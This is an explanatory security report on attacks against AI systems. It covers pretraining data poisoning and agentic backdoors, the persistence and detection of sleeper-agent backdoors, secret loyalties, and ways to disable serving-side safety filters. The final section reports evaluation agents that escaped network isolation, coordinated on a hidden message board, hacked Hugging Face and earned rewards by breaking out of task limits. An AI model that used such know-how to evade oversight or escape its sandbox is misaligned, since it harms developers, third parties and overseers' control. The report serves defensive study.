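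The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training tokens. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests worked about equally well whether the poisoned examples were mixed with 1,000 clean ones or 100,000.

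The figure of 250 documents applies to a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, but it is mostly a nuisance. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to write subtly flawed code or to favour a government. The team also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In another experiment, which made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. Frontier models are also much larger than the largest model tested, which had 13 billion weights. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poison changes with model size and during training, so the threshold may not stay at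 250.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

In October 2026, a team that included two of the same researchers tested a much more dangerous payload in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The command is fixed, but the attacker can change the program at any time. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands.

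They tried two triggers. The first was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The second was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. The table shows the share of prompts on which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. This share is higher than the rate for a single attempt.

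| Model size (weights) | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

These figures are for poison written as ordinary prose, such as a technical note that mentions the rule in passing. Sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour were far less effective, reaching only 3.2 percent with the file path on the largest model. This makes defence more difficult, because prose is harder to filter out of web data than conversations in a chat format.

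The poisoned models also passed ordinary tests. Those with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model, and they almost never issued the command without the trigger.

The attack needs many poisoned documents to work this well. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the attacker has to get about 500,000 documents into the training data. At the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated, the attacker would have to try to post on nearly 400 million pages. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts. Hu and colleagues didn't test the file path at such low rates. An attacker who can write directly to the developer's dataset wouldn't face this obstacle.

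Results for vaguer aims are less alarming. Graf and colleagues planted comments in training data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, poisoning 0.1 percent of the data raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.6 points after clean fine-tuning. The effect faded more in larger models, the opposite of the trend Hu and colleagues found. Fine-tuning on general conversations may weaken a broad preference but leave a specific rule about a rare situation intact, because nothing in those conversations contradicts the rule.

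### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained backdoors into language models and then put the models through standard safety training. According to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), the backdoors could persist, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, could hide them instead of removing them. A model can learn to respond only to the exact trigger, which makes it look safer to testers who use slightly different prompts.

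Hubinger and colleagues installed their backdoors by fine-tuning, which an outsider who posts on the web can't do, so their results may not apply to such an attacker. The experiment by Hu and colleagues partly addresses this gap. With the file-path trigger, the backdoor in their largest agent worked 92.0 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after training on safety preferences, and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. But their models were tiny by current standards, and the clean training didn't include a search for a backdoor.

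### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions, so a useful detector has to work even when the defender doesn't know the trigger or the payload. Microsoft's scanner relies on models' tendency to memorize poisoned examples. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, looks for recurring strings, and checks which of them change the model's output and internal attention in ways characteristic of a backdoor.

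The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (88 percent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 13. The scanner performed worse when the payload was insecure code, reconstructing a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models. It may also miss triggers that depend on context instead of a fixed string.

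Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorization when they tried Microsoft's method on a backdoor of their own. Their alternative trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The imitator never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts near the trigger. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the most relevant groups came first. The ranking for a backdoor that responded to obsessive Harry Potter fans scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a reconstruction of one of the *Sleeper Agents* models scored 0.40, against 0.17. The method suggests prompts for an auditor to investigate but doesn't decide whether a model has a backdoor, so it has no false-alarm rate to compare with Microsoft's. The researchers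 had added some groups related to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them.

Other detectors are designed to catch a backdoor when it activates. Linear probes, a simple kind of activation probe, separated triggered from normal behaviour in *Sleeper Agents*-style models with a reported score above 99 percent, where 50 percent is chance. An attacker who knows about the probe might train the backdoor to evade it. Another method compares a model's replies with a baseline. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports that this method was 92.5 percent accurate with no false positives, so every error was a failure to detect the backdoor. The test used only one backdoored model.

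The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* raised false alarms, labelling clean models "suspicious" because of anomalies that had nothing to do with a backdoor. A developer can't discard a model that cost $200 million on such evidence.

### Hidden loyalties

A secret loyalty is researchers' term for a model's hidden tendency to advance one person's or one government's interests whenever it can. An ambitious attacker would want this more than a backdoor that gives a fixed response to a fixed phrase. An insider could plant a secret loyalty by adding training examples, and a state could recruit the insider or work through a data vendor. Davidson and colleagues, whom Lamerton and Roger cite, see models that are secretly loyal to an institution's leaders as a key risk factor for AI-enabled coups. In that case, the company's own leaders might order the tampering.

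Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first models with a narrow version of such a loyalty. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights on about 60,000 artificial conversations. The models were meant to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, if doing so would benefit a certain politician, and otherwise to behave like normal assistants. The loyalty activated in about 70 percent of the conversations where it should have, in at most 2.5 percent of similar conversations that didn't meet the conditions, and in at most 1 percent of those about a different politician.

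The researchers then tested whether auditors who could only talk to the models would notice the loyalty. They tried five techniques, such as asking directly about loyalties or starting the model's answer for it. None worked unless the auditor knew the politician's name, even when the auditor knew what kind of user activated the loyalty. With the name, the best technique succeeded in 17 percent of attempts. An automated auditing agent had trouble even when it knew both the name and the conditions, partly because the unmodified 1.5-billion-weight model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70 percent of the audits of it.

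Inspecting the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated samples of 100 conversations for signs of trouble. When 12.5 percent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3 percent of the data was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was. A single confirmed example is enough to start an investigation, but these samples were small and the poison was blatant, openly encouraging political violence.

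The loyalties demonstrated so far fall well short of the ones people fear. Lamerton and Roger's models had one kind of harmful response to one kind of user, and the behaviour was less reliable in conversations unlike the training data. Draganov and colleagues showed that data that looks clean can give a model a preference for a politician, but a model that names Reagan as its favourite isn't working on anyone's behalf. Neither team planted a loyalty that both escapes inspection of the data and leads to harmful action, or tested a model that could pursue a plan over weeks. Lamerton and Roger also didn't give their auditors access to the weights, which might have made the loyalty easier to find.

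### Defences and what each one proves

Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from and who has handled it. A developer can use them to favor trusted sources and, after an attack, to find everything else that came from the supplier of the malicious data. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before text extraction, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot new additions. But provenance proves only where data came from, and a trusted source can be compromised.

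The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adds staging, which means holding all outside data in an area physically separate from internal systems until it passes automated screening. People review all or a sample of what the screening flags. The rule covers test data, prompts and code as well as training text. Staging proves only that data was screened, so its value depends on how well the screening detects tampering. The draft calls reliable detection an open research problem and today's best measures "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", so a developer that meets every requirement could still train on poisoned data. It requires companies to invest in better detection without assuming that a breakthrough will come.

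Digital signatures protect code and checkpoints after someone has approved them. The signer computes a hash of the file and signs it with a secret key, and the server rejects any file whose signature doesn't match. In the draft, only tested and signed code may run inside a weight enclave, and nobody may write code interactively there. If the developer also signs the test results together with the tested model's hash, a swapped checkpoint won't match the safety report. A valid signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since the signer approved it, and the approved code may include a compromised software package.

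Two-person approval stops an employee from changing the reward code or replacing a checkpoint alone. The draft recommends enforcing it technically, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act without the other. If one employee in a hundred would help an attacker, the chance that two chosen at random both would is one in 10,000. That estimate is optimistic because an attacker can recruit a particular pair, though vetting staff and rotating approvers make this harder. The second person may also approve a change without understanding it, since a small edit to a scoring program can look harmless to a tired reviewer.

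Tamper-evident logs help investigators work out what happened. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks every link after it. If the developer regularly gives the latest hash to an outside party, even an administrator can't rewrite the log unnoticed. The hashes only show whether entries have changed since they were written, so an intruder who controls the machine that writes the log can still record false information.

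Partial retraining tests whether the recorded data and code really produced the model. A verifier picks some of the intervals between saved checkpoints at random, repeats the training steps from the earlier checkpoint, and compares the result with the later one. If the verifier repeats a share *f* of the intervals and the attacker tampered with *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is about:

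1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

Repeating a tenth of a training run would catch tampering in ten intervals 65 percent of the time, but tampering in a single interval only 10 percent of the time. For a run that cost $200 million, this check would cost about $20 million. The repeated steps also rarely match the originals exactly, because chips differ in how they round numbers, so a small change could be mistaken for a rounding difference. The developer can make the computation fully reproducible, but this usually slows it down.

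A perfect match in partial retraining proves only that the training records are accurate. If the recorded dataset contains poisoned documents, repeating the training reproduces the backdoor and the check passes. Partial retraining can therefore catch an intruder who altered the run, but not someone who posted poisoned documents on the web before the data was collected.

Clean data is hard to guarantee, so Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to watch what a deployed agent does. Whatever the trigger, their agent eventually has to run the harmful command, and a sandbox, a list of permitted commands or a request for human confirmation can stop it. These safeguards work less well when the payload is slanted advice or a subtle flaw in otherwise good code. The monitors that screen an agent's actions are often language models themselves, so an attacker might poison their training data too.

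## Attacks on the software that runs and serves models

Monitors and filters are programs, so an intruder who controls the machines they run on can switch them off without poisoning any training data. The service then no longer does what the developer promised, even though the model may be the same one that passed the safety tests.

### The route of a request

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous bacterium. The developer has said that its service blocks such questions, limits what each account can do and keeps records of misuse. The question passes through several machines on its way to the model, and each carries out a different part of these safeguards.

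The question first reaches the gateway, which identifies the account, counts its usage and chooses a model to answer. Guo and Tomlinson list authentication and configuration errors among the main weaknesses of AI gateways. An intruder in the gateway can lift the usage limits, which makes it easier to copy the model by distillation. The intruder can also redirect the question to another model, such as a helpful-only version that the developer keeps for testers, and the customer would notice only that the chatbot was more compliant than usual.

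A classifier might score each question from 0 to 1 for danger and block anything above 0.8. An intruder who changes that threshold to 1 disables the filter without stopping the program, so a check that the classifier is running would find nothing wrong. An attacker may not need to break in if the gateway lets questions through whenever the classifier is too slow to respond. They can flood the classifier with long inputs and then ask a dangerous question. The operator can prevent this by refusing all questions while the classifier is down, but then the same flood takes the whole service offline.

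The inference server adds the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, to the user's message and generates a reply. If an intruder loads different weights, the developer's test results no longer apply to the model being served. Changing the system prompt is harder to detect because the weights stay the same and their hash still matches. For example, an intruder could add a statement that a particular customer is an authorized biologist.

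The server's accelerator then computes the reply. An attacker who controls the accelerator's driver or memory can change the model's answers, and the server's security software may not monitor either one.

Finally, the service checks the reply and logs the exchange. If an intruder stops the logging, the filters still work, but the developer can't find customers who keep trying to get past them, connect the accounts in a distillation campaign or reconstruct a break-in. Logs can also leak secrets. In March 2026 LiteLLM, which makes a widely used open-source gateway, reported that some customers' custom filters had caused the gateway to log API keys in plain text, so anyone who could read the logs could have used the keys.

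### Shared machines, firmware and long-distance links

Many of the weak points that Guo and Tomlinson name are in the layers beneath these programs. Cloud companies often separate tenants with containers, which isolate programs that share one operating system, or with virtual machines, which each have their own. A flaw in the shared layer can let a malicious tenant break out and reach the host machine or another tenant's memory. If that other tenant is running an inference server, the attacker may find unencrypted weights in its memory. An accelerator that doesn't clear its memory between jobs can also expose one tenant's data to the next.

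The draft ranks threats to firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls hardware, among the most significant. Firmware runs beneath the operating system with high privileges, so malicious code there can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. Attackers can reach firmware through the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart a server remotely. Researchers have found controllers that leaked credentials or gave outsiders full remote access. An attacker who takes over a controller can install new firmware or change how the server starts.

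Renting a whole physical server also gives a tenant enough access to attack its firmware. A malicious tenant could infect a server before returning it, and the cloud company might then rent it to an AI developer. Because wiping disks doesn't erase firmware, a developer that discovers an intrusion can't assume that a wipe has removed the intruder.

Companies that train one model across several data centres also have to protect the links between them. Microsoft connects some of its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables for such training. Someone who intercepts the traffic might read updates to the weights, or alter them to tamper with training. Encryption stops an attacker from reading the updates, and authentication lets the receiving site reject altered ones, but neither helps if the attacker controls a machine at one end of the link.

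Some hardware faults look like attacks. Defective chips sometimes pass the manufacturer's tests and later produce wrong results without warning, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. Operators look for these faults by screening chips and repeating calculations. The same checks can reveal some tampering, but staff who see wrong results every week may dismiss a real attack as another bad chip.

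Guo and Tomlinson give little evidence about how often attackers use these routes, so their list is more useful for planning defences than for estimating risk.

### Bit flips in graphics memory

Researchers have measured one of these hardware weaknesses in detail. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed closely together. A program that repeatedly accesses one row can disturb the charge in a neighbouring row and turn a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. This attack, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to touch.

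A single flipped bit can badly damage a model. A common 16-bit format stores each weight as one sign bit, five exponent bits that set its scale and ten bits for its digits. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to 32,768, which can overwhelm the other values in the layer, while flipping the last digit bit changes it to about 0.5005, which hardly matters.

*GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on Nvidia GPUs with GDDR6 memory, which is common in workstation and gaming cards. The attack flipped bits in memory, which reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80 percent. It doesn't change the model file on disk, so the file's hash still matches, but the copy in GPU memory stays corrupted until the server reloads it. An operator who regularly tests the running model on questions with known answers would probably notice a drop that large.

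Later attacks targeted the whole computer. *GPUBreach* (2026) flips bits in page tables, the maps that determine which parts of the GPU's memory each program can use. This lets the attacker read and write any of that memory, including another program's weights. The attacker can then take over the entire computer by corrupting data that the GPU's driver uses on the main processor. Two other attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, appeared at about the same time. According to heise online, GDDRHammer doesn't lead to full control of the computer, and GeForge does so only if the owner has switched off the IOMMU, a hardware barrier between devices and main memory.

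Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that most of the 25 cards tested with GDDR6 memory were vulnerable to these two attacks. The researchers had not managed to compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory. Nvidia recommends error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair small errors. ECC reduces the usable memory, slows the card somewhat and isn't available on every model.

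ECC was enough as long as attackers could cause only a few errors. It typically repairs one wrong bit in a group and detects two, so several flips close together can get past it. *GPUThor* (2026) notes that the four earlier attacks produced only tens of bit flips per memory bank, mostly by accessing the chosen rows at an even rate. *GPUThor* uses uneven access patterns to cause more flips and attack cards with ECC switched on.

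The attacker has to run a specially written program on the same GPU as the model. A tenant of a shared machine may be able to do that, but an ordinary chatbot customer can't. Data centres for frontier models also tend to use high-bandwidth memory, which is designed differently from GDDR6. Google paid the GPUBreach researchers $600, while it sometimes pays $43,000 for a serious flaw in Chrome, and heise online infers that the company doesn't consider the danger great. The attacks matter most to companies that run open-weight models on rented, shared cards.

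### Model files that run code when opened

Opening a model file can run an attacker's code before the model itself runs. For years, most PyTorch models were saved in pickle, a format that many Python programs use to store data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and an instruction can call almost any function available to Python, including one that starts another program. Someone who adds such an instruction to a model file can take over the computer of anyone who opens it, even if the model works perfectly.

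Guo and Tomlinson report a significant increase in incidents involving malicious models on platforms such as Hugging Face. Companies that download models because they can't afford to train their own face the greatest risk. A frontier developer that stores its checkpoints as pickle files is also exposed. A training run may load one checkpoint on thousands of machines, so an intruder who can overwrite that file could gain control of all of them.

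Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, avoids the problem by storing no instructions. The file starts with a short header that gives the name, shape and position of each table of weights, and the rest is raw numbers. A program loads the file by copying the numbers into memory, so the file can't run anything unless that program has a flaw. Some models still come with separate Python code that the user has to approve, and the format doesn't protect against that code.

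Scanners help with files still in the older pickle format. They list the functions a file would call, without running it, and flag suspicious ones. Attackers can look for a harmful function that the scanner doesn't flag, so it is safer to allow only the few functions a model needs. Since early 2025, PyTorch has restricted loading this way by default. A company that has to use an untrusted pickle file can also open it once in a sandbox and save the weights as safetensors. But neither scanning nor conversion removes a backdoor trained into the weights, because the backdoor is in the numbers themselves rather than in code that the file runs.

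### Supply-chain attacks on AI software

Attackers can also reach a company's machines through the software it installs. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package named torchtriton to PyPI, the public index of Python software. PyTorch had a genuine component with the same name on its own server, but the installer downloaded the public copy instead. People who installed PyTorch's test builds for Linux in the last week of the year got the malicious package, which collected files and login keys from their computers. The stable version of PyTorch was not affected.

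The LiteLLM gateway suffered two attacks of this kind in 2026. Companies use it to reach models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others through one interface, so it holds the keys to their accounts with these providers. The first attack came through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner used in LiteLLM's build pipeline (the automated system that tests and publishes new versions). JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the pipeline always installed the newest version of Trivy and never checked its hash. When attackers released a malicious version of the scanner, it ran inside the pipeline and stole LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

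On March 24 the attackers used these credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, which quarantined them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malware searched each computer for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets.

A bug in the malware helped to expose the attackers. The malware in one version ran every time Python started and also started Python itself, so copies multiplied until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a user named McMahon traced a frozen machine back to the package. Without this bug, the malware might have stayed hidden for much longer.

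Estimates of the damage are uncertain. Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organizations. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, adds that the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines. The attackers did not necessarily use the exposed credentials.

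In May, malware infected the devices of two OpenAI employees. Attackers had inserted it into TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building websites, as part of a wider campaign. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the malware stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories the two employees could access. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property.

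Those repositories also held signing certificates, which an operating system uses to confirm that an app comes from OpenAI. With a certificate, an attacker could have made malware look like a genuine ChatGPT app. OpenAI found no sign of this but replaced the certificates. It gave Mac users until June 12 to update their apps, because revoking the old certificate at once could have stopped newly installed copies of its real apps from opening.

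After an earlier incident involving Axios, another software package, OpenAI had begun to configure its machines to reject very new package releases. The new settings would have protected the two infected devices, but they hadn't been applied to them yet.

### The second attack on LiteLLM

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a master key exposed on May 27, when a configuration file containing it was added to one of LiteLLM's public code repositories. The key was for a platform that the company used to run AI agents. Staff removed the file and noted that they should revoke the key, but they never did.

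On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found an access token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The agents on the platform only needed to propose code changes, but the token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub account and gave full control of every repository. The attacker used it to steal more tokens, including those of two engineers.

LiteLLM normally required an engineer to start each release and a special account, locked to a device in its office, to approve it. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker got past the two-person check by posing as both engineers, using one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it. Wang acknowledges that the attacker could also have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule, though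 that would have left more obvious traces.

The malicious version, 1.107.0, went out at about 11:40 UTC on October 21. LiteLLM noticed it shortly before 13:00, took it off PyPI by 13:23 and removed the last infected container images an hour later. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads in the meantime. Some of these were probably automated, so the number of victims is unknown. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials gave access to.

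In LLMjacking, criminals run AI models on stolen accounts and leave the victims with the bill. They also get around the model developer's account controls, because their requests appear to come from a customer the developer has already vetted. If the developer closes the account, it cuts off the victim, and the thief moves on to another stolen key.

These attackers wanted credentials, and none of the cases shows an outsider switching off a frontier developer's safeguards. But the October attacker had full control of a gateway's code for 11 days and could have published a version that skipped the content filters for certain requests or sent those requests to a different model. Customers might have taken far longer to notice such a change than to notice a program that stole their passwords.

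### Gateways with default keys

Some gateways are open to attack without any malicious update. Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that anyone could reach from the internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key (Shriki 2026, *Off Guard*).

Wiz then used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to look for ways to turn this access into control of the whole machine. Claude Code found one in the gateway's safety features. LiteLLM lets administrators write their own filters as small programs, which the gateway runs. Anyone with an administrator's key could submit any program as a "filter" and run it with full privileges. From there, an attacker could steal the credentials the gateway uses in the company's cloud account.

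Another flaw made the part of the gateway that connects models to outside tools accept a made-up access token. Wiz confirmed that attackers could exploit it on hundreds of gateways. LiteLLM fixed other serious flaws during the year, including one in the code that checks API keys.

These gateways belong to customers, and a frontier developer is likely to guard its own more carefully. But many companies put their own filters and spending limits in the gateway, and they can't rely on these controls if an attacker gets the key that protects them.

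### Which defences would have worked

No single measure would have stopped all of these attacks.

| Defence | What it would have stopped | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting only packages with a known hash | The 2022 PyTorch attack; the March attack, both in LiteLLM's pipeline and at its customers | Customers who chose to upgrade to version 1.107.0 in October |
| Waiting a few days before installing a new release | The infections at OpenAI; all three malicious LiteLLM releases | Flaws in software that is already installed |
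| Checking signatures | The March uploads, if the thieves couldn't get the signing key | The October release, which LiteLLM's own pipeline signed |
| Installing fewer components | Attacks through packages that a service doesn't need | Attacks on the gateway itself |
| Patching quickly | Break-ins through known gateway flaws | Malicious updates, which it would have installed sooner |
| A separate network for management controllers | Attacks on firmware that start from an ordinary server | Every package attack described here |

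Pinning, or choosing a fixed version, works best with hashes because attackers can change what a version label refers to, as they did in March with labels for the Trivy scanner. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that in October the labels "latest" and "main-stable" also pointed to infected container images, which are packaged copies of a program with everything it needs to run. A customer who asked for the stable version could therefore have received the malware.

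Signing software offers little protection if an attacker controls the system that does the signing. LiteLLM began signing its container images after the March attack, but in October the intruder controlled the signing pipeline. In November LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key, so there is no stored key to steal. This would not have prevented the October release, because a compromised pipeline can still produce valid signatures. Stricter control over who can change the pipeline would have helped more, as would revoking the exposed key in May.

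In the May campaign, attackers compromised more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the official package of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using that package. Minimal container images also reduce exposure by leaving out every program that the service doesn't need.

Waiting before installing new releases conflicts with patching quickly. A one-day delay would have protected customers from the October release, which was available for less than three hours. But a delay also leaves known flaws open, and attackers can learn how to exploit a flaw by studying its published fix. AI has made this much cheaper, as Epoch AI showed with fixes for the Firefox browser. A sensible compromise is to delay routine updates and have someone review urgent security fixes for immediate installation. LiteLLM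 now also sends fixes for its most severe flaws to a private registry first, which lets teams that use the registry install them before attackers see the details but leaves everyone else exposed for longer.

Other measures limit the damage after an attack. One is a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a product, including those that came with other packages. Many people who had never chosen to install LiteLLM had it on their machines because another AI tool depended on it. A company with an up-to-date list could find out in minutes whether it had version 1.107.0. Even a delay of hours matters, because the attacker was quick to test stolen credentials.

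Independent logging sends records to a separate system, where the serving machines can add entries but can't change or delete them. An intruder who takes over a gateway then can't erase the evidence, and a sudden gap in the records is a warning sign. Someone still has to monitor the records for suspicious activity. The October attacker moved around LiteLLM's systems for 11 days before the malicious release, and Wang believes the attacker used several stolen identities to make the audit logs look normal.

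## When the model under test is the intruder

A developer can also bring an intruder into its own network by testing a model that is good at hacking. To find out how much damage the model could do, testers let it write and run code, and they turn off the classifiers that would normally block an attack. The model therefore has the fewest restrictions during testing, when its developer knows least about it.

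Engineers have long used sandboxes to hold untrusted programs, but an ordinary program looks for flaws in its sandbox only if somebody wrote it to. A model that can find zero-days may search for flaws in the sandbox, or in anything connected to it, if that would help with its task. Repeated attempts add to the danger, as they do with persistent human attackers. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping on each attempt has an 86 percent chance of escaping at least once in 20,000 independent attempts.

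In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got past their network isolation and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on August 26, is the most detailed account of why its defences failed.

### What the environment was meant to block

The models were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI was selling a version of that model to the public.

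Each attempt ran in its own container with no direct connection to the internet, because OpenAI wanted to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and to see what each model did on the network. But agents that write software often need to install packages of other people's code, so OpenAI ran Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, inside its research network. Containers could then get packages without contacting public sites.

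This arrangement is common and safer than letting every container download packages itself. But Artifactory could connect to both the containers and the internet, so the isolation depended on Artifactory having no serious flaws.

Many research workloads also used the same credential to log in to Artifactory. Agents found they could use it to save files there, and agents in separate tests began leaving each other messages. They didn't need to exploit a software flaw to do this. A shared login also makes it harder to trace an action to a particular test.

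### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI later traced the first file that agents saved in Artifactory to April 20. In May, agents started posting notes asking for files they couldn't get. On May 26, some of them used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and also noticed cases of forbidden internet access. The report doesn't mention any action in response.

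On June 26, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons, but signs of an attack are easy to dismiss when they come from a test of attack skills.

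The agents' activity became so heavy that Artifactory went down late on July 4. On July 5, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt copy. They also removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the routes the agents had exploited. The incident response leaders still didn't understand the significance of the message board, although on-call staff had identified it more than a week earlier.

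OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again through Artifactory.

Patching the flaw and restarting the service is a normal response to a break-in, and it can work if the intruder has gone. Here the intruders were the agents being evaluated, so restarting the evaluation let them back in. They had also just shown they could find unknown flaws in Artifactory, so fixing the known ones was weak evidence that the service was safe.

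### Detection and damage

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19 a security tool at OpenAI detected unusual activity in the company's research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and alerted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. The companies then realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI had taken 11 days to detect that its models were online again, and by then Hugging Face had contained the intrusion.

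At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster. They went from a single worker to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also copied a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Many companies download models from the site, so tampering could have spread widely. One agent did change a private code repository and propose an update, but the change never reached a release.

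The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On July 19 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or on how its products worked. But an intruder trying to stay hidden might have used the security tool's credentials to interfere with it.

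### How OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside critics explained it

Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July. Its investigators had recovered about 17,600 agent actions over roughly four and a half days, and their timeline shows in detail what the victim could see. OpenAI's timeline goes back to April and includes the weeks when its staff could have stopped the activity before it reached Hugging Face.

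OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew in other agents. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks would therefore have taken away much of the agents' reason to look for another way to get the answers.

But OpenAI's findings suggest the problem was not so rare. When its researchers reviewed earlier training, they found that models had sometimes earned rewards by breaking out of a task's limits. In one of the training runs for the main research model, attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common over time. Weak isolation had allowed training to reward the behaviour that isolation was supposed to prevent. So even if no outsider tampers with training, a developer can be wrong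 to claim that it gave a model the intended aims.

OpenAI also let two staff members of METR, an AI evaluation group, and a contractor from the safety organization Redwood Research study the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day hack that agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. The blog post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, found this account far more alarming than OpenAI's. It praised some of OpenAI's practical fixes but criticized the company for reflecting little on its decisions and safety culture.

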